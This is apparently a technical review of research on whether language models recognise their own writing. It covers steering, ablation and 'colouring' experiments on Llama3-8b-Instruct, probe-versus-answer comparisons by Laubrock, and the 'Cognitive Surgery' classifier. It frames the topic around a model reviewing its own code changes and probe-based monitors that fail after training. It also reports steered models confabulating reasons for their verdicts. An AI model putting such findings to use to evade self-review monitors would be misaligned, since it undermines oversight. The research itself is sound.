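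One of the negative texts is an encyclopedic passage about the self-reference effect, a finding in the psychology of memory. The passage contains the word "self" several times but is still on the "not mine" side, so the direction doesn't simply respond to that word.

Ten extreme cases can't show how the direction treats ordinary text, and extremes tend to exaggerate the most colourful part of a signal. Still, if the direction tracked only authorship, I would expect some dull texts by the model near the top, and none of the top five is dull. Tone seems to be a large part of what the direction tracks. When Ackerman and Panickssery steered with a very large multiplier, the output degenerated into repetitions of "good", which also suggests that tone is involved.

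Even if the direction only represents friendly assistant prose, it may still describe the model accurately. Llama3-8b-Instruct may have no more specific representation of its own writing, in which case it would use this direction to judge whether it wrote a text. Projecting texts by other assistants onto the direction would test whether it is specific to Llama3-8b-Instruct. If a cheerful paragraph by GPT-4 scored as high as one by Llama3-8b-Instruct, the direction would only separate assistants' writing from people's.

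The difference matters for code review because pull requests are technical and rarely cheerful in tone. If code behaves like the technical prose among the extreme texts, a reviewing model's activations would sit towards "not mine" for every change, including its own. A threshold chosen on summaries would then miss all of the model's own changes, and researchers would have to compare code only with other code.

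Differences between AI and human writing can reverse from one kind of text to another. Laubrock trained a probe on the activations of the OLMo 2 7B base model to separate AI-written news from human news, then applied it to short chat messages. The probe ranked the AI message as more AI-like than the human one in only about 38% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers that used only words or strings of letters showed the same reversal, so it came from the texts rather than from the model. The probe was trained to detect AI writing in general, not the model's own, but a self-recognition direction built by contrast with human texts could have the same problem.

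### Other contrasts

The obvious way to remove general assistant style from the direction is to contrast the model's own texts with another model's, which should leave something closer to "mine". But it is hard to find correct answers from which to build the direction, particularly for code. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports balanced accuracies between 49.4% and 58.2% for models asked whether they had written a piece of code, when the code was either their own or another model's. The best result came from Grok on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, where it answered "yes" for 89% of its own code and 72% of other models'. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 attempts.

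Filtering for correct answers would still yield pairs from most of these models, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right about both texts. The resulting direction would reflect the model's decision to claim a text and contain very little evidence of authorship. Labeling the texts by their true author, rather than by the model's answers, is safer. This method finds whatever distinguishes the texts, so a separate test is needed to show whether the model treats that difference as a sign of its own authorship.

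Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, made texts from different models easier to tell apart by adding a signature. They added a sparse random vector to a model's residual stream while it wrote. A second step used a language model as a detector, and the signature could be recovered from the detector's own activations with over 98% accuracy. A contrast built on such texts would have a strong signal, but it would mostly track the signature and reveal little about how a model recognises unmarked text.

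Another option is to keep the text identical and change only the turn it appears in, as Li and colleagues do. Every word then has a counterpart, so style, topic, tone and length cancel, and the experimenter doesn't have to filter by the model's answers. This isolates the role mark, the internal difference between a text in the assistant's turn and the same text in another turn. Because style cancels, this contrast can't be used to find any trace of it, so it is of little use for a review in a fresh conversation.

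A direction built without any authorship labels can still change which texts a model claims to have written. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) grouped activations by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one is much more likely than the rest. It then took the main direction along which the groups differed. Steering with this direction made the model claim or disclaim nearly every summary, whether the model or a human had written it. The effect came mainly from positions outside the text being judged.

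## Steering a model to claim or deny authorship

The direction built from Llama3-8b-Instruct separates texts that the model correctly claimed from texts that it correctly denied. To test whether the direction also influences the model's answers, Ackerman and Panickssery added multiples of it to the residual stream while the model judged one text at a time, and counted how often the model claimed to have written the text.

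### Adding the direction at the answer

Of the layers and multipliers tested, steering worked best at layers 14 to 16, around the middle of the model's 32 layers, with multipliers between 3 and 6. Adding the direction made the model claim that it had written every text, including those written by humans, and subtracting the direction made it deny writing any of them. Without steering, the model claimed about 35% of the texts it hadn't written.

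Larger multipliers did worse. With a multiplier of 10 at layer 16, the model claimed only about 80% of the texts it hadn't written. In early layers, steering had little effect or even the opposite effect, usually because the output had degenerated. Ackerman and Panickssery repeated the test on two sets of texts they hadn't used to build the direction, one of them from Quora. Steering again became effective suddenly at layer 14, peaked at layer 16 and then quickly lost its effect.

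Activations in models like this one usually grow from layer to layer, so the same multiplier has a stronger effect in an early layer. But gradual growth can't explain the sudden jump at layer 14.

### Control over the claim is not recognition

A model that claims every text as its own, or denies every text, has a balanced accuracy of 50% at telling its own texts from others', which is chance. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, object on these grounds that steering doesn't improve self-recognition, because it determines what the model claims regardless of who wrote the text.

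They are right, since steering raises every text's projection by the same amount and leaves the gap between the model's own texts and human ones as it was. To improve recognition, an experimenter would have to widen that gap, for example by stretching each activation's distance from the average projection m:

h becomes h + β(v·h − m)v

With β = 1, the edit doubles every text's distance from the average along v. This should make the model's answers more accurate if the direction carries evidence of authorship that the model underuses. If the direction carries only the decision to claim a text, the edit should instead make the model more confident in the same answers. Ackerman and Panickssery report no such experiment.

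Zhou and colleagues made the answers more accurate by using a classifier outside the model. For each of three models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B), they collected final-layer activations for texts of known origin and found the 64 main directions for each group of texts. They then assigned each new text to the group whose directions captured more of its activation, and pushed the activation strongly towards the matching answer. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on single texts rose from 39.4% to 83.3%. The gain comes from the classifier that sorts the activations, since the push would make the model give a wrong answer just as reliably. Their method therefore also controls what the model claims, although its success shows that the activations contain information about who wrote a text.

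### Authorship or agreement

Steering might simply make the model more likely to say yes to any question, including "Did you write this?" Ackerman and Panickssery checked this with an unrelated yes-or-no task about recognising people's names. At layer 16, positive steering had no effect on the task, and negative steering had a modest effect once the multiplier was high enough. Steering also had scattered effects at a couple of earlier layers. A second control task gave similar results.

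A general tendency to agree therefore doesn't explain why positive steering makes the model claim texts. Negative steering is less specific. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest this is because the direction runs from "self" to "not self" rather than from "self" to "other", so its negative end overlaps with other kinds of negation. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, which could also arise if their clean-up step had left some preparation to say "No" in the direction.

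Negative steering also pushes the model away from particular words. When asked whether the abbreviation of Maine is "Me or Mn", the model switched from "Me" to "Mn" under negative steering with a multiplier of 8. Positive steering didn't cause the opposite mistake, even with a multiplier of 12. The model still abbreviated Mexico as "Mx" when "Me" was the alternative. A pull away from "me" or towards "no" could matter in code review, because a reviewer steered hard enough to stop claiming a change as its own might also become more likely to reject it.

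Some of the examples against the agreement explanation are weak evidence, because steering with the direction still pushes the model towards the letter A. In one, the user said that someone else had written a text and asked whether the model agreed, with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B. Positive steering switched the answer from "Yes" to "No", so the model disagreed with the user and in effect claimed the text. But when "Yes" was option A, steering could not change the answer. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a strong existing bias in the model, but a push towards A would explain both results.

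The same problem affects two examples in which steering seemed to change the model's identity. With positive steering, the model answered that it was Optimus Prime, which the prompt described as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla. With negative steering, it denied being LLaMA, Meta's AI assistant. In both prompts, "I am" was option A. The main steering result doesn't have this problem if claiming authorship was option A in half of its prompts, as it was in the recording prompts, because a pull towards A would then produce that claim only half the time.

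### Answers in the model's own words

Steering also changed the model's free-form answers, which don't require it to choose a letter. Ackerman and Panickssery showed the model a news passage about lawsuits over election rules and asked who had written it. Without steering, the model guessed a journalist, perhaps at *The New York Times*, CNN or NPR. With positive steering, it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" It also claimed the text under positive steering when told to answer a similar question about the passage with only "Mine" or "Someone else's."

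The model gave no reason for claiming the news passage, but it did give one for denying a passage written in the style of a chat assistant. The unsteered model had accepted this passage as "highly likely" to be something it would say. Under negative steering, it rejected the passage, explaining that the tone was "more formal and investigative" than its usual conversational tone, although the passage began with "I'm happy to help". The steering determined the verdict, and the model then produced a reason to fit. A model's explanation of why it claims or denies a text is therefore poor evidence of how it decided.

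Steering also affected answers that had nothing to do with authorship. Asked for an example of an AI assistant, the unsteered model named Alexa. With negative steering it described one called Rosa, and with positive steering one called Samantha, "designed to assist me (a human)". Ackerman and Panickssery argue that the direction evokes a notion of self broader than authorship. But the "me" in the Samantha answer is a human user, so the direction may partly encode speaking in the first person, whoever the speaker is. The nonsense produced under very strong steering also fits this reading, because it contained many "I"s when the steering was positive and many "it"s when it was negative. These are a handful of selected outputs, and there is no count of how often steering produced similar ones.

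### Removing the direction

To test whether the model normally relies on the direction, Ackerman and Panickssery ablated it at the position where the model answers. On three datasets, the model then claimed to have written far fewer texts.

Ackerman and Panickssery report a decrease of 50–60% in the text of the paper, but in the caption of the version published at a 2025 conference, they write that claims fell from about 50% to under 30%. Both can be true if the decrease is relative, since reducing a 50% rate by 50–60% leaves 20–25%. The decrease can't be in percentage points, because that would take the rate to zero or below. The caption alone supports a relative drop of at least about 40%.

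Ablation had no effect on the control tasks, so general damage to the model is an unlikely cause. It had no effect on the base model either, though this is less informative because the base model couldn't recognise its own texts even before ablation.

The drop doesn't show whether the model became worse at recognising its own texts, because the published rates combine those texts with human ones. The table gives two hypothetical outcomes that would produce the same rates.

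| | Own texts claimed | Human texts claimed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| After ablation, if recognition is lost | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| After ablation, if the model is only more reluctant to claim | 38% | 18% | 28% |

If the model can no longer tell its own text from others', it was using the direction to do so. If it still can but claims authorship less often, the direction helped it make the claim, but the information about who wrote the text came from elsewhere.

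One free-form answer looks more like reluctance. With the direction ablated, the model denied having written the assistant-style passage and concluded that it was "definitely not me", even though it described the passage as "a response from a large language model like myself" and said the tone was consistent with how it was programmed.

A second ablation measures recognition more directly. Ackerman and Panickssery removed the direction from the tokens of the texts themselves and counted how often the model became less confident in the correct answer. If the direction were irrelevant, this would happen in about half of the trials. When the model judged one text at a time, its confidence fell in 55.6% of trials on SAD, the dataset of continued texts, and 58.1% on the Quora texts. When it chose between two texts, its confidence fell in 52.9% of trials on SAD, which is within the range of chance,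 and 55.9% on the Quora texts. The direction therefore seems to carry only a little of the evidence that the model uses. Ackerman and Panickssery had expected this, because a vector built from a few hundred short texts is unlikely to capture everything about a writing style.

### Colouring the text

Ackerman and Panickssery also added the layer 16 direction to every token of the text that the model was reading, at every layer, but not at the answer position. They call this "colouring". When they then asked the usual question, colouring made the model more likely to claim or to deny both SAD and Quora texts, depending on the sign of the added direction.

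Colouring also worked when the model had to choose between two texts. The model answered "1" or "2", and neither label means "mine", so the direction can't have worked just by making the model more likely to say "I" or "yes". Its effect had to depend on which text Ackerman and Panickssery coloured. They conclude that colouring changes how the model perceives the text.

Colouring may have worked more simply, without changing how the model reads the text's style. The answer position attends to the text's tokens, so it could pick up an added "mine" signal directly from them. The layer 16 direction is a good candidate for such a signal because it comes from the moment just before an answer, so it may represent the verdict itself. The model treats the coloured text as its own in either case, but the result would help explain ordinary recognition only if colouring changed how the model reads the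 style.

Without steering, the model's own texts also differ very little from human texts along the layer 16 direction. Their average values were higher by only 0.0054 on SAD and 0.0061 on Quora. If these are projections onto a direction of length 1, even a multiplier of 1 would add more than 150 times the natural difference. If they are cosines, the ratio would be smaller. Colouring probably pushes texts well outside the range the model normally encounters.

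*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports a different result from a related experiment, which steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct along an entropy direction built without authorship labels. Without steering, the model gave an average probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. Steering in either direction on only the tokens of its own summaries reduced the first figure to about 0.06. The probability for human summaries stayed low throughout, and no setting made the model claim one.

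The two experiments used different models and directions, so they don't contradict each other. But the 70B result suggests that disturbing a text in almost any way can make it look unfamiliar and lead the model to deny writing it. Such damage might partly explain the denials that Ackerman and Panickssery got by colouring. It is much harder to see how damage would make a model claim a human text, so the claims are better evidence that their direction is related to authorship.

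### From text features to a decision

Ackerman and Panickssery built a direction at every layer and measured how strongly activations on the text's tokens aligned with it. Alignment was strongest in layers 4 to 6, where the model's own texts already produced a stronger response than human ones. The response was spread over many tokens and appeared even when the model read the text without any question about it. It also appeared in the base model. They think the model is responding to features of the text, whether or not it is asked to judge anything.

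In the middle layers, the signal appears at the end of the prompt. Around layer 16, it peaks at the word "assistant" in the header and at the position where the model answers. Between layers 14 and 16, the projection at the answer position becomes highly correlated with the probability that the model claims the text, and remains so in later layers. This doesn't happen in the base model, or in the chat model when the role labels are missing.

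Ablating the direction in layers after 16 has no effect, even though the direction still predicts the answer in those layers. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the decision is fixed by layer 16, and suspect that later layers combine it with the answer options to select a token. If so, the later layers still carry the decision, but editing it there comes too late to change the answer.

The high correlation at the answer position is partly expected, because the direction came from cases in which the model was about to claim or deny a text correctly. The correlations between values on the text itself and the answer are a better test, and they are small. For the chat model's own texts, the correlation between the average value along the layer 16 direction and the probability of claiming the text was 0.108 on SAD and 0.154 on Quora. For human texts, the correlation with the probability of denial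 was −0.125 on SAD and −0.141 on Quora. These are negative, as expected, because the model should be less likely to deny a text that is further towards "mine".

Based on the squared correlations, the direction accounts for only about 1% to 2.4% of the variation in the model's answers, so this measurement leaves out most of what makes the model more or less willing to claim a text. Averaging over all tokens and layers may have hidden a stronger relationship at particular tokens or layers.

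The base model's own texts also had higher values along the direction than human texts, but those values weren't correlated with its answers. Post-training may therefore have taught the model to use a difference it could already represent. However, nobody has shown that the early response to the text causes the decision at layer 16. An experimenter could test this by removing the direction from the text's tokens only in layers 4 to 6 and checking whether the signal at layer 16 weakens.

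### Random directions and other models

In the control tasks, Ackerman and Panickssery steered the model with the same direction but asked it different questions. They do not report asking the authorship question while steering with other directions, such as random ones of the same length. That control would show how much steering of that strength affects authorship claims regardless of direction.

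A random direction is unlikely to make a model claim every text when added and deny every text when subtracted, so the main steering result probably holds without a random-direction control. The lack of that control matters more for ablation and for the denials caused by colouring, where general disturbance could account for part of the effect. For ablation, random directions would be too weak a control, because removing one usually changes an activation very little. A fairer control would remove other directions along which the activations have equally large components.

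Laubrock cites work by Torop and colleagues (2026) in which steering along a direction that distinguishes a concept well could still promote the opposite behaviour. Steering therefore might not have changed Llama3-8b-Instruct's authorship claims as expected.

No one appears to have published a replication of the steering, ablation and colouring results on another model in 2025 or 2026. Ackerman and Panickssery expect their findings about self-recognition to extend to larger models and other families, but they base this on behavioural tests of Claude and GPT models, not on edits to activations. Ardoin and colleagues steer models to leave a detectable signature in the text, not to change what a model says about authorship.

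The entropy experiment on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is the closest later result. Steering at all token positions across layers 0 to 28 could raise the model's average probability of claiming a summary to about 0.99 or lower it to about 0.05, whether the model or a human had written it. The test used only 20 summaries of each kind. Steering only the tokens before the summary raised the probability for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71 and left the probability for the model's own summaries mostly unchanged. This steering therefore increased the model's tendency to claim texts before it had processed any of the summary.

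The two models also differ in where the edits work. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* places the critical layers within the first 20 to 30 of 80, while steering in Llama3-8b-Instruct works best halfway through the network. The larger model may determine authorship earlier, or the entropy direction may act on an earlier stage of the same process. Testing both directions in the same model would help distinguish these explanations.

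## Comparing what the model represents with what it answers

The authorship direction in Llama3-8b-Instruct explained only a small part of the variation in the model's answers. The activations may also contain evidence about authorship that doesn't affect the answers, so a model that reviews pull requests and denies writing any of them could still process its own changes differently. An experimenter can look for such evidence by scoring a probe and the model's answers on the same texts. If the probe identifies the author correctly on texts where the model answers wrongly, the information is present but the model isn't using it to answer.

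### Sensitivity and criterion

This comparison needs a score that doesn't depend on how readily the model says "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, provides one. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the answers separate two kinds of text. The criterion, c, measures the overall lean towards one answer. With h and f again standing for the rates of "yes" to the model's own texts and to everyone else's,

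d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ (z(h) + z(f))

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the model does no better than chance, and a positive c means that it is biased towards answering "no". Four imaginary models show how the two measures can vary separately.

| Model | "Yes" to own texts | "Yes" to others' texts | d′ | c |
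|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some ability, little bias | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Same ability, strong lean to "no" | 10% | 2% | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| No ability, strong lean to "no" | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.88 |
| Texts ordered the wrong way round | 2% | 10% | −0.77 | 1.67 |

The last three models would all look like constant deniers, but only one of them has no information about who wrote the texts.

When a model gives nearly every text the same answer, graded scores work better than counts of "yes". The experimenter takes the log-odds of the two answers for each text and uses these scores to calculate the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen one of the other kind. The experimenter then converts the AUC to d′ using d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

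Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −3, −2 and −1 for three of the model's own texts, and −2.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for three texts by others. The model's own text scores higher in only two of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.22 and d′ is −1.08. A stronger inclination to say "yes" would raise all six scores. If each rose by 5, the model would claim every text, but its own text would still score higher in only two of the nine pairs.

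Sampling noise in a small test can push sensitivity below chance, but an answer bias cannot. If noise isn't the cause, some property of the texts must be moving the answers in the wrong direction, which means the model is responding to a real difference but misreading it. Llama3-8b-Instruct scored 40.6% on one-sentence summaries without context, which corresponds to a d′ of about −0.3.

### Six model families judging "human or AI"

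Laubrock used these measures to compare probe results with the models' answers in six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions: Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. The models read German texts and answered whether a human or an AI had written each one. The study shows that a model can represent a difference in authorship and still answer wrongly. It does not directly test whether a model can tell its own writing from another model's, because none of the six had written the test texts.

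The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles, and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock cannot share them because of copyright, confidentiality and a lack of consent from the students who wrote the human chats, so other researchers can't check the authorship results on the same texts.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI chat messages and, in a pilot, judged them alongside two other commercial models. Under any of five prompts, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. The confidence ratings show that the models failed for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 (a d′ of roughly 0.7 to 1.8), so it had useful information but was strongly biased towards answering "human". GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which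 is below chance and can't be explained by bias alone. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged only whether an AI had written the messages, not whether they had written them themselves.

For the open-weight models, Laubrock trained probes at the last position of the prompt and reports their results at two thirds of each network's depth. He kept all texts derived from the same human original together in either the training or the test set, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a topic. When he shuffled the labels, the probes performed at chance. The table compares the probes with the answers to an identical plain prompt and gives the lowest and highest d′ among the six families.

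| | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, median of all models | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Base models' answers | −0.68 (Qwen3 8B) to −0.05 (OLMo 3 7B) | −0.36 (Qwen3 8B) to 0.60 (OLMo 3 7B) | −0.12 (OLMo 2 7B) to 1.64 (Gemma 3 12B) |
| Post-trained models' answers | −0.81 (Gemma 3 12B) to 0.28 (OLMo 2 7B) | −1.01 (Qwen3 8B) to 0.07 (Gemma 3 12B) | −0.49 (Gemma 3 4B) to 0.68 (Gemma 3 12B) |

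The probes identified authorship well in every test, but the models' answers did so in almost none. A classifier based only on word counts did at least as well as the probes, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two sets. The information the models failed to use was therefore ordinary differences in wording rather than hidden knowledge about authorship.

The negative values describe graded preferences and do not mean that the models gave many wrong written answers. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. That answer could also depend on the order of the options. The OLMo 2 base model answered "AI" for 89% of the chats with one order and for none with the other. Laubrock averaged the scores over both orders.

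Several post-trained models seem to have associated AI writing with the wrong features. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and Apertus treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI. In these chats, the human messages had more adjectives and long words, while the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose, but he can't test this with his data.

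Telling a model what proportion of the texts were AI-written mostly changed its criterion, or how readily it answered "AI". When Laubrock raised the stated proportion from 20% to 80%, the criterion shifted towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model kept giving nearly every text the same answer. Sensitivity, or how well the model distinguished AI texts from others, changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Telling a model that half the texts are its own may therefore not stop it from habitually denying authorship, which is another reason to record answer probabilities.

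### Where post-training changes the answer

Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version. The average change across the six families was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 hardly changed on average. The average change across three wordings of the prompt was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with every wording, so the overall decline does not reliably predict the change in any single model.

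This seems to conflict with the finding that Llama3-8b-Instruct could recognise its own texts but its base model could not. Laubrock points out that the tasks differ, and that post-training might improve self-recognition while distorting judgements about AI text in general. Nobody has yet tested both tasks on the same pair of models.

To find out where the change happens, Laubrock compared OLMo 2 and Apertus before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. On the textbook summaries, the value for Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at this stage, and the value for OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50.

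He first "stitched" the versions together, taking the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other. With the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, Apertus scored 0.59. The reverse combination scored −0.50, so the early layers were enough to produce the difference between the versions. But both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, which means that stitching also has effects of its own. It can't show that the early layers compute the judgement.

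Activation patching shows which positions in the prompt carry the change. The experimenter runs the base and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same prompt and copies the activations at chosen tokens from one into the other. At layer 16, copying the activations on the text made almost no difference in either model. Copying those on the question after the text made the base version of Apertus score −0.42 and the fine-tuned version 0.41, so the difference between the versions transferred with the question's activations.

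By the middle of the network, the change in both Apertus and OLMo 2 was in the activations after the text, where the model uses the text to answer. In Llama3-8b-Instruct, the signal tied to the answer also appears after the text in the middle layers. Below layer 14, the activations on the text carried part of the change in Apertus but none of it in OLMo 2.

Probes give similar evidence. On the text tokens, a probe trained on the base model worked almost as well on its post-trained version. At the last position, where the model answers, it lost an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in d′ in the upper third of the network. A monitor that uses a probe at this position may therefore need a new one after each round of training, even if the model's representation of the text has hardly changed.

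When Laubrock shifted Gemma 3 12B's activation at the answer position towards the average for AI chats, the model became more likely to answer "human". This is largely the same finding as the model's below-chance score, because the same activations produce the answer. But it means an experimenter can't use the sign of a direction built from true labels to predict which way steering will move the answer.

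Because the German texts are private, Laubrock repeated the analysis with public true and false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base version of Apertus, probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. The evidence for a gap between representation and answer therefore doesn't rest on private data alone. Fine-tuning closed this gap by raising the d′ of the answers to the maximum of 4.54, so post-training doesn't always make a model's answers worse.

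### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock then tested whether training data could change how OLMo 2 7B answers. He fine-tuned copies of the base model on the same 20,000 conversations. For some copies, he added about 2,000 judgements of news texts to the training data, with correct labels in one version and random labels in another. He trained a further version to answer an unrelated yes-or-no question about the same texts.

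| Test texts | d′ after correct labels | d′ after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbook texts but made them worse on chats. Training on the unrelated question had neither effect. Probes could still detect the authorship of the chats about as well as before (1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model), so the training had changed how the model used this information.

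The fine-tuned model seems to have relied on the differences between AI and human news even on these chats, where they are misleading. The base model's news probe ranked the chats in the wrong order, and its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers. Classifiers that counted words or strings of letters in the same news texts reached only 0.32 and 0.43. The fine-tuned model was therefore probably using something it already represented before fine-tuning, beyond simple word counts. A model trained to recognise its own summaries could make the same kind of mistake on code.

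### Finding the model's own texts with "Cognitive Surgery"

Zhou and colleagues test something closer to self-recognition, because their models had to tell their own texts from those written by people and other models. Human experts, ChatGPT and the study's three open-weight models wrote the texts, which answered questions on subjects such as finance, medicine and law.

Their classifier uses the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. They stack the activations for a model's own texts as the rows of a matrix Hₛ and apply singular value decomposition:

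Hₛ = UₛΣₛVₛᵀ

The columns of Vₛ are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the activations' total squared length lies along each. Zhou and colleagues keep the first 64, which together define a subspace for the model's own texts. They build another subspace from the texts of the other author. For a new text with activation h, they compare the length of its projection onto each subspace, which they call projection energy:

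Eₛ = ‖Vₛᵀh‖ and Eₒ = ‖Vₒᵀh‖

If Eₛ is larger than Eₒ, the classifier attributes the text to the model. For example, suppose that in three dimensions the model's own subspace contains the first and second axes, and the other author's subspace contains the first and third. For h = (3, 1, 2), Eₛ is √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.2 and Eₒ is √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.6, so the classifier attributes the text to the other author. The first axis doesn't affect the decision because it belongs to both subspaces.

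The final step adds a vector of length 100 to the activation. The vector's direction comes from the weights that the model's output step uses to score the chosen answer word, so adding it directly raises that word's probability. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Against humans | Against ChatGPT | Against Qwen | Against Llama | Against DeepSeek | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
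| Qwen3-8B | 99.50 | 94.25 | – | 65.74 | 73.50 | 83.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.25 | 76.06 | 63.48 | – | 59.95 | 66.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 98.25 | 95.00 | 86.25 | 72.54 | – | 88.01 |

(The four accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B actually average 66.69.)

The averages combine very different accuracies, depending on who wrote the other text. Qwen3-8B's activations separate its texts almost perfectly from human ones but much less well from Llama's. The high scores against humans and ChatGPT may largely reflect the style of newer chat models, while the comparisons among the three open-weight models are closer to a test of self-recognition. Most accuracies in these three-model comparisons are between 60% and 74%, which is still above chance.

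Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method awakens an awareness the models already had. But a separate classifier makes the decision, so the accuracies measure only how well that classifier can decode authorship. Increasing the edit strength beyond 100 hardly changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy, as expected once the model always gives the classifier's answer.

The explanation for the models' unaided failures is also doubtful. Zhou and colleagues argue that information is lost when a model converts its last activation into token probabilities. With equal numbers of texts from each source, lost information would pull accuracy towards 50%, but Qwen3-8B scored only 31.9% against Llama. Unless many of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no", it tended to label the texts the wrong way round. If all its replies were "yes" or "no", reversing them would have given 68.1%, slightly better than the subspace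 method's 65.7%.

Zhou and colleagues claim that models fail to recognize their own writing when shown a single text, and they cite the scores of at most 50.3% that Ackerman and Panickssery reported. Those scores are from the base model, and the chat model did better on the same test. Zhou and colleagues' own experiment supports the claim better, because all three models they tested gave weak answers.

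### Baselines for a representation of self

A probe that separates a model's own texts from others' may be detecting vocabulary, layout or AI writing in general. An experimenter should compare the probe with simpler classifiers trained and tested on the same texts before calling its signal a representation of self.

Word counts are a natural first baseline for probes. On Laubrock's chats they beat the median probe, and on his textbook summaries they were so accurate that no probe could have done noticeably better. If word counts alone can sort a set of texts perfectly, a probe's success on those texts can't show that the model represents anything more than word counts. Another baseline uses surface statistics such as text length, sentence length and punctuation.

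Input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before any layer processes them, are also a useful baseline. A probe on their average reached a d′ of 1.48 on the chats, about as good as probes on deep layers. If a probe on a middle layer does no better than this baseline, the result is no evidence that the network has computed anything about the author.

Even a very accurate probe may rely on surface features, so these need checking. Ardoin and colleagues trained a probe to separate each model's short news summaries from human ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUC of 99.2% without the original article, while perplexity did no better than chance. Removing capitals and punctuation and matching lengths barely changed accuracy, which is good evidence that the probe didn't depend on those features.

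The probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's own summaries was 98.00% accurate when the machine-written texts were Llama's and 98.65% accurate when they came from Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, so it had learned to separate machine text from human text. The accuracy of the probe trained on Ministral's activations fell from 99.9% to between 77% and 81% when the texts came from Llama models. Ardoin and colleagues infer that the signal is partly specific to each model. Length could also contribute, since Llama-3.1-8B's summaries were closer in length to the human ones (an average of 31 tokens, compared with about 26) than Ministral's were (44).

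A general detector of machine text is therefore an essential baseline. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3-8B. The probes separated human texts from texts by Cohere, GPT-4, Llama and Mistral models with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. They still averaged 0.93 to 0.99 when trained on texts from one of these models and tested on texts from another. They came close to their best performance with between 10 and 100 training texts.

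Differences in the test data may explain why Quaremba and colleagues found good transfer, while Laubrock found that a probe trained on news ranks chats the wrong way round. Quaremba and colleagues tested transfer between parts of the same benchmark, and the directions they found were only moderately similar across benchmarks. The models that wrote Laubrock's AI chats also had instructions to imitate private messages. A general detector is therefore a fair baseline only if it works on the kind of text being tested.

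A probe's signal counts as a representation of self only if it still beats the general detector when the other texts come from AI assistants, and if a probe on the activations of the model that wrote the text does better than a probe on another model's activations. The probe's scores should also predict the model's answers about which texts it wrote, including its wrong answers, better than word counts do. The news probe did this for OLMo 2's answers about chats.

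## Recognition through surprise and through remembered intention

A probe that separates a model's own texts from others' may detect only differences that word counts would also reveal. The model has two kinds of evidence of authorship that word counts don't contain. Its predictions show how likely it would have been to write each token. If it wrote the text earlier in the same conversation, its stored activations may also still contain information about what it was about to write. Researchers have studied both in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the second in Anthropic's Claude models as well.

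### Surprise and entropy

Before each token, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The surprise of the token that then appears is

S = −log p(token)

so an improbable token has a high surprise. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, the unit of both is the nat. Suppose that only two tokens are possible.

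- If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.33, and S is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one.
- If their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, H is 0.69, and S is 0.69 whichever token appears.

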